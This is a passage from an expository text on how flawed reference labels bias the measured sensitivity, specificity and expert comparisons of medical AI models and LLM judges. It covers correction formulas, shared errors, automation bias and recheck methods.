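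|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.5% | 69.2% | 78.4% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 68.0% | 84.0% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| 90% | 78.4% | 89.2% | 38.5% | 69.2% |

The true figure is 80% in every cell. The reference's false alarms lower measured sensitivity, because the model usually labels those cases negative. Cases that both the reference and the model miss raise it, because they no longer count as positives that the model should have found. When the condition is rare, most of the reference's positives are false alarms, so measured sensitivity falls below the true figure. In this example, the two effects cancel at a prevalence of one third. Between one third and two thirds, both sensitivity and specificity look better than they are.

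Measured sensitivity can vary widely even when the model and the labels are good. A model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, tested against the panel from the first example, would have a measured sensitivity of 65% if its errors were independent of the panel's. Depending on how the errors overlap, the measured value could range from 63% to 100%. Chavoshi and colleagues also report this 37-point range.

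### Fifty lung cancers and ten radiologists

To measure this bias, researchers need cases with both expert labels and a much more accurate answer to check them against. For *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected chest X-rays from 50 patients with pathologist-confirmed lung cancer and 50 people with normal CT scans. Bone, the heart or another structure partly hid 23 of the cancers, and 8 were not visible on the X-ray.

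Ten chest radiologists from seven institutions, each with at least nine years' experience, read the 100 X-rays independently and without any clinical information. Huh and colleagues turned these readings into five reference standards: the opinion of the most experienced radiologist, a majority vote, a consensus between two radiologists at one institution, a consensus among three at another, and a latent class model of all ten radiologists' readings.

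Majority votes found about two thirds of the cancers, and adding voters barely raised that share. Average sensitivity was 65.3% for panels of three, 66.3% for five, 67.3% for seven and 68.0% for nine. If each reader had independently found two thirds of the cancers, a majority of nine would have found about 86%, so the radiologists were evidently missing many of the same ones. Larger panels did eliminate the few false alarms, raising specificity from 98.4% with three readers to 100% with seven.

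Huh and colleagues then scored a commercial nodule detector, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, against each standard.

| Reference standard | Its own sensitivity | Its own specificity | Model's measured sensitivity | Model's measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | – | – | 82.6% | 100% |
| Most experienced radiologist | 70.2% | 94.2% | 87.0% | 86.6% |
| Majority of seven | 68.8% | 100% | 94.6% | 85.5% |
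| Consensus of two | 62.2% | 100% | 97.5% | 83.5% |
| Consensus of three | 60.4% | 98.2% | 94.1% | 82.1% |
| Latent class model | 72.6% | 100% | 97.4% | 90.0% |

According to the paper, every expert standard overstated the model's sensitivity by 4.0 to 14.9 percentage points and understated its specificity by 10.0 to 17.9 points. The figures in the paper's table give 4.4, not 4.0, as the smallest overstatement of sensitivity.

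By majority vote, the panel of seven found about 34 of the 50 cancers. The model found about 41, including roughly 32 of the panel's 34 and 9 of the 16 the panel had missed. The majority vote labels those 16 faint cancers as negative, so the model's measured sensitivity becomes about 32 out of 34 instead of 41 out of 50, and its 9 correct detections count as false alarms. The model raised no false alarms on the healthy controls, so all its apparent false alarms under the majority vote were real cancers.

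If the errors had been independent, a reference with 100% specificity would have left measured sensitivity unbiased at 82.6%. The rise to 94.6% therefore comes from the model and the majority vote tending to miss the same cancers. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015) gives a constructed example of the same effect. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have typhoid. A reference with no false positives finds 100 of them, and the new test finds 160. If the test's errors are independent of the reference's, it finds 80 of the reference's 100 cases, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.4 among the patients with typhoid, the test finds 96 of those 100 cases and only 64 of the others, so its measured sensitivity is 96%. The figures for Lunit's model and the majority vote imply a similar correlation of nearly 0.5. Huh and colleagues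 suggest that the model learned from X-rays on which experts could see the cancer, and so came to miss the same cancers they do.

A more accurate reference didn't give a more accurate estimate of sensitivity. The latent class model came closest to pathology but overstated the AI system's sensitivity by almost 15 points. The single radiologist overstated it least, apparently because two errors partly cancelled. That radiologist raised false alarms on about 3 of the 50 controls, and when the AI system correctly cleared them, they counted as missed cancers. Of the cancers the radiologist found, the AI system found about 94%, close to its share of those found by the panel of seven.

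The choice of reference also changed how useful the model seemed as an assistant. Another ten radiologists read the X-rays first without the model and at least a month later with it. Measured against pathology and CT, the model raised their sensitivity from 66.4% to 72.8% and their specificity from 94.2% to 97.7%. Measured against the majority vote, sensitivity rose by only 2.8 points and specificity did not measurably change. Whenever the model helped a radiologist find a cancer that the panel had missed, the finding counted as a false alarm under the majority vote.

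The size of these biases is specific to the study, which used one task, one product and 100 X-rays, half of them showing cancer. Two of its authors had received research grants from Lunit. In a population where 1% of people have cancer, specificity would be barely understated, because the missed cancers would be a tiny share of the negatives. Sensitivity could be understated instead of overstated. A test on 50 controls can't rule out that the panel's true specificity is 99%. If it is, then among 10,000 X-rays at 1% prevalence, the panel would correctly label 69 as cancer and wrongly label 99 as cancer. The model's measured sensitivity would then drop to about 39%, less than half its true value.

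### Correcting the score

A developer who knows the reference's error rates can run the formulas backwards. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the best-known correction. They wanted to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes:

true share with the condition = (share called positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

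The formula uses the reference's sensitivity and specificity. In the first example, the panel calls 13.5% of patients positive, so the formula gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%, which is the true prevalence.

Applying the formula again to only the patients the model flags lets us correct the model's sensitivity. The perfect model flags 100 patients and the panel calls 90% of them positive, so the corrected share of flagged patients with cancer is (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 100%. All 100 flagged patients have cancer, and 100 patients have cancer in total, so the corrected sensitivity is 100% instead of 66.7%. Staquet and colleagues published a formula in 1981 that combines the two steps.

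*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that applied this correction to a cell test for precancerous changes in the anus. Checked against biopsies, the cell test had a measured sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 89%. The researchers assumed that biopsy has 74% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and the correction raised the cell test's figures to 89% and 96%. They took the biopsy error rates from a study of colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, so the large correction depends on biopsies being equally reliable at both sites.

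### What happens when the error rates are guesses

Small errors in the reference's assumed specificity cause large errors in the corrected result. In the example with the perfect model, the panel's true specificity is 95%. A developer who assumed 96% would get a corrected sensitivity of 90.5%, and one who assumed 94% would get an impossible 112%.

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, works through a case with a measured sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. If the reference has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the corrected figures are 91% and 86%. If it has 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, they become 85% and 100% (the formula gives 101.5%). Both corrections use the same study data, so the data can't show which is right.

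Rare conditions also cause problems for the correction, because it subtracts the expected false alarms from a small number of positives. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the correction can give impossible results when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. In a study of tooth decay where the reference called about 5% of teeth positive, it put the sensitivity of two detection devices at 104% and 109%. In another part of the same data, where the reference called 92% of teeth positive, it put prevalence at 120% and lowered one device's specificity from 81% to 4%.

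A corrected estimate can fall within the possible range and still be too uncertain to use. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues correct the results of a rapid HIV test given to 225 pregnant women, 12 of whom tested positive. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which was estimated from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

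A developer who gets an impossible result at least knows that something is wrong. Edwards and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible error rates and discarding combinations that the data rule out.

### What happens when errors are correlated

Shared errors can produce a corrected score that is wrong but looks reasonable. Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity is scored against the panel from the first example. The model and the panel share 6 misses among the 100 cancers and 11 false alarms among the healthy patients, whereas independent errors would produce about 2 of each. The correction raises the model's measured sensitivity from 64.4% to 95.0%, so an estimate about 16 points too low becomes one 15 points too high, even though the developer knows the panel's error rates exactly.

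The correction would also have failed in the lung cancer study. Because the majority vote had 100% specificity, the formula would have left the model's sensitivity at 94.6%. It would have raised the model's specificity to about 110%.

In a supplement to their comparison, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated several patterns of dependence, and every correction they tried performed poorly. They suggest latent class models that allow for dependence, though these require assumptions about which errors occur together. Sherwin thinks it is reasonable to assume independence when the test and the reference work by different mechanisms. That might be true of a blood test and a scan, but it isn't true of a model and a radiologist looking at the same X-ray. Labels extracted from written reports are an intermediate case. The extraction program is not especially likely to misread a sentence when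 the tumour is faint, but the radiologist who wrote the report may have missed the same faint tumour as the model.

### Correcting the scores that AI judges give

Developers now use the same correction when one AI model judges another's answers. The judge is the imperfect reference, and developers estimate its error rates from a smaller set of answers with human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%, so weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

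The correction is unstable when it relies on few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often recommendation systems suggest items that aren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a larger set of 164 labelled pairs of review comments to estimate how well GPT-5.4 recognised similar comments, and found 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity. It then corrected results for 65,704 pairs, explicitly assuming that these rates were the same for all of them.

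Assuming that a judge has the same error rates for every model can reverse a comparison between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those scores with a single set of error rates for both models widened the gap to 33.0 points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 49.3).

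The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction magnified this mismatch because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Fiedler recommends checking a judge's error rates for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

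Human labels for the judge's answers have errors too. Lee and colleagues treat these labels as correct and leave disagreement between people to future work. If the annotators and the judge accept many of the same wrong answers, the judge's measured error rates will be too low and the correction too small.

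## When the model and the labellers make the same mistakes

As the previous section showed, corrections for a faulty reference standard fail when the model and the labellers make mistakes on the same cases. The covariance term measures how common these *shared errors* are but doesn't show what causes them. The causes matter because developers can prevent only some of these errors.

### How shared errors arise

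A model and a radiologist can make the same mistake because the image lacks the information they need. In the lung cancer study by Huh and colleagues, 8 of the 50 cancers did not show on the X-ray, so a model and a radiologist would probably both miss them, even if they had nothing else in common. Only other information, such as a CT scan, would reveal the mistake.

Other shared errors arise because the same experts label the training set and the test set. Suppose a hospital's radiologists habitually dismiss faint shadows behind the heart. They label many such shadows "negative" in the training set, and the model learns to dismiss them too. If the same radiologists label the test set, the model's misses are counted as correct. Testing on new images, the usual safeguard against memorisation, doesn't help here because the new labels reflect the same habit. Occasional slips do less harm because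 they follow no pattern that a model could learn.

Labellers can also pick up the model's errors if they start from labels it drafted. AI judges can share errors with the models they score because both learned from similar data. *JABER* (2026) notes that people who use the same interface may also make correlated judgements.

### Labels that start from a model's draft

People who review a model's suggested labels tend to accept them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main task, the workers marked which themes came up in 200 quotations from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five workers labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama.

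GPT-4's suggestions had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against labels made without them, and 0.79 when scored against labels from workers who had seen them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers endorsed rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so a developer who checked only agreement between workers would have thought the labels had become more reliable. The suggestions didn't save the workers any time.

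These themes are a matter of interpretation, so the workers who followed GPT-4 weren't necessarily wrong. They weren't experts, but experts seem to respond similarly. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' average agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

Medical labellers also keep most of what a model drafts. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, three annotators corrected an AI system's outlines of lesions in 16 photographs, and 90% of the lesions in the corrected versions came directly from the draft. One annotator added 20 haemorrhages, about doubling the number in the draft, while the other two added one between them. The paper attributes this to the first annotator's habit of marking more haemorrhages than colleagues. But the counts would look the same if the AI system had missed real haemorrhages and the other two annotators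 had failed to add them.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI system, but they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the system at a rate of about 7%. The system's estimate influenced their final answer nearly as much as their own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure.

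A model's help can make labels more accurate but less suitable for testing that model. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Labellers working alone are wrong on 100, including 5 of the model's 50. Their labels disagree with the model on 140 cases, so its measured error rate is 14%. With the model's help, the labellers are wrong on only 40 cases, but 30 of those are model errors that they accepted. Their labels then disagree with the model on only 30 cases, so its measured error rate is 3%, below the true rate of 5%.

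Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because nothing in a draft shows what it leaves out. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that radiology readers were vulnerable to automation bias, but it didn't test how they respond when the AI system misses an aneurysm.

Drafts don't always sway the labellers. For *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists labelled 893 pathology reports starting from a language model's draft, and also labelled 196 of them without it. Kappa differed by only 0.015 on average with and without the draft. The task was to extract information from written reports, where a draft is probably less likely to change someone's mind than when they are judging a faint mark on an image. Labelling a subset without the draft takes little extra work and can show whether the draft influenced the labels.

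### Fifty knee X-rays and two sets of labels

If a model's training labels and test labels come from the same source, a good score may partly reflect that source's habits. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) examined how this affects a test of an AI assistant in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training to decide whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student labelled the set twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with the assistant, in random order. In the assisted session, students gave their own diagnosis, saw the assistant's answer, and then made a final decision.

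The X-rays came from a public collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, with grades from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe). Grade 1 is doubtful, and grade 2 or higher counts as osteoarthritis. By the public labels, 25 of the images were grade 0 and 25 were grade 2 or higher. The assistant had learned from other images in the same collection, with labels from the same source. The researchers chose the 50 images so that the assistant would be right on exactly 35, because students would have little reason to question a near-perfect assistant.

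The assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the public labels, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002). The researchers then asked one radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the images without seeing the public labels or anyone else's answers, and to settle their disagreements in a meeting. This panel graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.45). Two secondary tests showed a small gain, so the assistant may have helped a little.

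The gain shrank mainly because the doubtful images were dropped, not because the labels changed. On the same 27 images, the gain is not significant with the public labels either. On the 23 doubtful images, seeing the assistant's answer moved 116 decisions towards the public label and 26 away from it. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images, the gain almost vanished if they counted the doubtful ones as negative, and was again not significant if they counted them as positive.

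Baltay and colleagues found no sign in their images that the assistant had inherited mistakes in the public labels. Its answer matched the public label on 17 of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label (61%), and on 18 of the 22 where the panel agreed with it (82%). The panel found osteoarthritis in five knees with a public label of "healthy", and the assistant had flagged three of them. If the panel is right, the assistant and the public labels were both wrong about the other two, and students who accepted the assistant's "healthy" on those images got credit for it under the public labels. The researchers chose the images to give the assistant a fixed mix of errors, so the set can't show how often such shared errors occur in general.

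The panel may not be closer to the truth than the public labels. Its readers gave higher grades on average (1.43 against 1.22), and Baltay and colleagues caution that the readers may simply have been calibrated differently. The readers also agreed poorly before they met, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the yes-or-no question. The experiment is therefore better evidence that conclusions depend on the choice of labels than that the public labels are wrong. Even the personality results depended on that choice, as more extraverted students were less accurate by the public labels but not by the panel's.

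### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the key for scoring others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

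Developers often use a panel of models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference standard was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts the number of judges, n, and this correlation, r, into a number of independent votes:

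effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For the nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

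Hard cases seem to explain only a small part of this. The panel's accuracy was 22 percentage points lower than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each pair, accounted for 7% to 14% of that gap. Some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset.

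The problem also occurs with newer and more accurate models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Five much weaker open-weight models, each used with two different prompts, gave ten judges whose errors had a correlation of only 0.21, equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

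More independent votes don't guarantee better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with the five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that panels of models from different families did worse than independence would predict. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

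Sometimes models agree on a "wrong" answer because the label is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that was marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. A model's disagreements with the labels can therefore be a good guide to label errors. But correcting only the labels that differ from a model's answers causes problems if the developer then uses the corrected labels to score that model.

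### Rechecking only the disagreements

The FDA rejects rechecks limited to disagreements because they leave shared errors uncorrected. The thousand-case X-ray test from the first section shows how much this can distort a score. The model and the panel disagreed on 56 cases. If the developer rechecks those cases with a method that is never wrong and finds that the panel was wrong in 20 of them, the other 36 still count as model errors, but the 10 errors the model shared with the panel still count as correct.

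| | Original labels | After rechecking disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5.6% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Sensitivity | 83.0% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Specificity | 95.7% | 96.7% | 96.0% |

The original labels made this model look worse than it is, and the rechecked labels make it look better.

Rechecked labels can still give a more accurate estimate than the original ones. Subtil and colleagues consider a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, a prevalence of 10%, and two fallible comparators that each have 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If all errors are independent, their formulas give the test a measured sensitivity of 56% against one comparator alone, and 94% if the second comparator settles disagreements between the test and the first. The second estimate is much closer to the true 90%, but it is too high, and Subtil and colleagues consider overestimating a test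 a more serious mistake in medicine than underestimating it.

Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) used this kind of recheck in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, which tested how well four models could pick out the relevant papers for a medical review from 790 titles and abstracts. They flagged a human label for review if Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 contradicted it in all ten runs. Two reviewers then made the final decision after seeing the original label and the models' answers, and changed five labels from "include" to "exclude".

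The changes may well be right. Fagerberg and colleagues explain that the original reviewers had kept related publications, such as trial protocols, in their library without using them in the final analysis. But the procedure couldn't find a relevant paper that both the original reviewers and the models had rejected, and seeing the models' unanimous answers may have swayed the reviewers. Changing just five labels can also affect the scores. A model that rejected all five papers could reach a sensitivity of at most 94.9% (93 of 98) under the original labels, but 100% under the corrected ones. This matters less for the study's main question, which was how performance changes as a model screens more abstracts at once.

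### Blind relabelling that includes agreements

A fairer recheck includes a random sample of the cases where the model and the label agree. The developer mixes these with the disagreements and hides the model's answers, the original labels and which cases were in dispute from the reviewers. Because the sample is random, the developer can use its error rate to estimate how many errors exist among all the agreements.

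In the thousand-case test, a developer might recheck all 56 disagreements and a random 200 of the 944 agreements. The sample would contain about two of the ten hidden failures. Scaling two in 200 up to all 944 agreements gives about nine hidden failures. Adding the 36 errors among the disagreements gives an estimated error rate of 4.5%, close to the true 4.6%. But the estimate is imprecise, because two errors in 200 are compatible with a total error rate anywhere from about 3.7% to 7%. The developer would need a much larger sample to support a claim of a very low failure rate.

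Some medical studies hide the model's output from the people who set the reference standard. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, two senior radiologists read 229 CT scans without seeing the AI system's results, which they looked at later only to explore the errors. *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* first compared a model's outlines with versions that experts had corrected. During revision, the researchers stopped treating the corrected versions as an independent reference, and two experts outlined 18 cases from scratch without seeing the model's outlines or each other's. The researchers picked those cases by hand, so the cases may not be typical.

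Blinding stops the model's answers from influencing the labellers, but it doesn't stop the labellers from missing things that the model also misses. Finding these shared errors takes someone with different habits or, better, different information.

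## Comparing models with experts when the labels are uncertain

Claims that an AI system is "as good as experts" or "better than experts" usually rest on comparing the system's score with the score of a few experts who took the same test. If other experts supplied the labels, both scores measure agreement with those experts, so a model can score higher than a radiologist even if it is wrong more often.

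### What "expert-level" can mean

A developer who calls a model expert-level may mean that it agrees with the panel as often as an individual expert does, agrees more often than an expert does, or is right more often than an expert is. Neither of the first two claims implies the third.

Suppose three radiologists label 1,000 X-rays by majority vote. Each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, so the majority is right on 896 X-rays and wrong on 104. A fourth radiologist of the same skill takes the test, along with two models.

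| | Agreement with the panel | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth radiologist, independent errors | 73.8% | 80% |
| Model that repeats 80 of the panel's mistakes | 80.6% | 75% |
| Model that repeats none of the panel's mistakes | 73.6% | 84% |

Scoring against the panel's labels makes the model that repeats the panel's mistakes appear more accurate than the radiologist when it is less accurate, and hides the other model's advantage over the radiologist.

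The comparison also depends on whether the expert sat on the panel. A member of this panel agrees with its majority on 84% of cases, while an outsider of equal skill agrees on only 73.8%, because the member's own vote counts towards the majority. A developer can avoid this advantage by recruiting outsiders or by using a leave-one-out comparison. This method removes each expert from the panel in turn and scores both that expert and the model against the remaining members.

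A leave-one-out comparison needs each expert's own labels, but public datasets don't always keep them separate. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all judged clear enough to grade. The researchers had to reconstruct which dermatologist gave which diagnoses, and could do so for only 78 cases. The dermatologists had listed more possible diagnoses and been less confident in those 78 cases than in the other 240, so the comparison covers unusually uncertain cases.

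*Discrepancy Ratio* (Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of the same name that doesn't need a panel label. The discrepancy ratio compares how much a model's answers differ from each expert's with how much the experts' answers differ from one another. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a version based on agreement, dividing the model's average agreement with the experts by the experts' average agreement with each other. A result above 1 means the model does better than the average expert. On two medical imaging tasks, Lovchinsky and colleagues found that their models had better discrepancy ratios than even the best expert.

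"Better" here still means closer to the other experts, so the ratio can rank a model that repeats the experts' mistakes above a flawless one. Any two of the three radiologists above agree on 68% of cases. A flawless model would agree with each of them on 80%, which gives a ratio of 1.18 if percent agreement is the measure. A model that always gave the radiologists' majority answer, including in the 104 cases where the majority is wrong, would agree with each of them on 84% and get a ratio of 1.24.

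### Expert scores as coin tosses

Experts can also get low scores simply because the labels are contested. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this by comparing an expert's answer to the toss of a biased coin. Suppose three out of five radiologists think a heart is enlarged, so the majority label is "enlarged". Another radiologist who is as likely to say "enlarged" as those five were has a 60% chance of matching the label. In general, if a share p of experts back the majority label, another expert's expected accuracy is p.

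Random guessing on yes-or-no questions has an expected accuracy of 50% whatever p is. The expert's lead over a guesser is therefore 40 percentage points when p is 0.9, 10 points when p is 0.6, and zero when p is 0.5. On 100 cases, an expert has about a 99% chance of scoring at least 80% when p is 0.9, but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance when p is 0.6. Small tests make the comparison even less reliable, because a random guesser has a 5% chance of scoring at least 80% on ten cases.

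Rare findings lower an expert's F1, which combines sensitivity and precision. If m is the share of cases with a positive majority label, the coin-toss model gives

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

An expert who agrees with the majority label on 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases (p = 0.9) has an expected F1 of 0.90 when half the cases are positive, 0.64 when 10% are, and 0.15 when 1% are.

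In this model, an answer counts as correct if it matches the majority, even if the majority is wrong. An expert who spots tumours that most colleagues miss would therefore score below p on those cases.

Elangovan and colleagues also say that any classifier, human or machine, has an expected accuracy of about 60% when p is 0.6. That seems too strong. Suppose experts in general would split 60–40 on every case in a test, and a panel of five supplies the labels by majority vote. The panel would choose the more popular answer 68% of the time, so a model that has learned to give that answer would score 68%, while an individual expert would score 54%. Elangovan and colleagues cite simulations by Richie and colleagues in which models had an F1 of 67% and people 57%, and they point out that chance could produce scores in this range. But a model that predicts the popular answer would keep its lead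 however large the test was.

### Five radiologists label, three more take the test

Elangovan and colleagues tested their model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Five radiologists had independently labelled each X-ray, and three others had labelled the same set. The researchers gave the X-rays to four AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1), asked a yes-or-no question about each finding, and grouped the results by how the first five radiologists had voted.

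The three other radiologists had an average F1 of 0.89 when the five labellers were unanimous and 0.55 when the labellers split 3–2. The 0.89 leaves out four findings that were positive in fewer than 10% of the unanimous cases, and including them lowers it to 0.71. Accuracy, which doesn't depend on how rare a finding is in this way, fell from 95% to 63%, close to the 60% that the coin-toss model predicts for a 3–2 split.

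The models' average F1 nearly matched the radiologists' on the 3–2 splits but fell further behind on unanimous cases. A score for the whole test can hide this difference. Elangovan and colleagues point to earlier claims that models read CheXpert images at expert level, based on an F1 across five findings of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists.

The table shows Gemini 3's results for two findings. "Support devices" are equipment such as tubes and pacemakers.

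| Finding | Labellers' vote | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 66% | 63% |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 98% | 91% |
| Enlarged heart | All | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 81% | 75% |
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
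| Support devices | All | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% |

For enlarged hearts, the gap in F1 is 2 points overall and 35 points on unanimous cases. But only about six of the 162 unanimous cases were positive, so the larger gap depends on a handful of images. The result for support devices is much stronger evidence because almost half of the 345 unanimous X-rays showed a device. Gemini 3 was wrong on 28% of them, while the radiologists were wrong on 2%.

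Gemini 3 has a higher F1 score than the radiologists on the 3–2 splits, partly because of how F1 is calculated. Answering "yes" to every one of those questions would give an F1 of 0.67 for enlarged hearts and 0.73 for support devices, also above the radiologists' scores. The radiologists are still more accurate than Gemini 3 on both findings, though by a smaller margin than on the unanimous cases.

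Contested cases can also make a weaker model look better. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gemini 3 on the 3–2 splits but worse on the unanimous cases. But a large number of contested cases can still separate good models from bad ones. Elangovan and colleagues reanalysed a test in which language models judge how two sentences relate. On 1,599 pairs where only three of five annotators chose the majority label, four models scored between 50% and 61%. On 5,759 unanimous pairs, they scored between 69% and 89% and ranked in the same order.

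Their analysis of about 200,000 mammograms adds less evidence about human experts. Two doctors had read each mammogram and no third was available for comparison, so the researchers simulated one by picking at random from the existing labels. This simulated doctor always scores 100% where the two doctors agreed.

### Scoring by level of agreement

When experts score poorly, Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. A report should also give the number of labels per case, the number of cases at each level and the share that are positive. Readers can then rely mainly on the cases where the experts agreed and treat comparisons on the others with caution.

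But this method provides little information about hard cases, where a doctor may most need help. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* grouped skin lesions by how confident dermatologists were in their own diagnosis, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It reports balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Dermatologists' confidence | Dermatologists | AI system |
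|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.508 | 0.754 |
| 2 | 0.588 | 0.761 |
| 3 | 0.662 | 0.767 |
| 4 | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| 5 | 0.899 | 0.820 |

A developer who tested the system only on lesions that dermatologists felt sure about would conclude that dermatologists are better. On the lesions they were least sure about, the dermatologists did about as well as guessing and the AI system did much better. The confidence intervals for that group are wide, but those for the next group, where the system led by 17 points, don't overlap. One dermatologist's confidence and agreement among several are different measures, but both can help find the hard cases. A biopsy can usually show whether a lesion is melanoma, so a developer can still score such cases.

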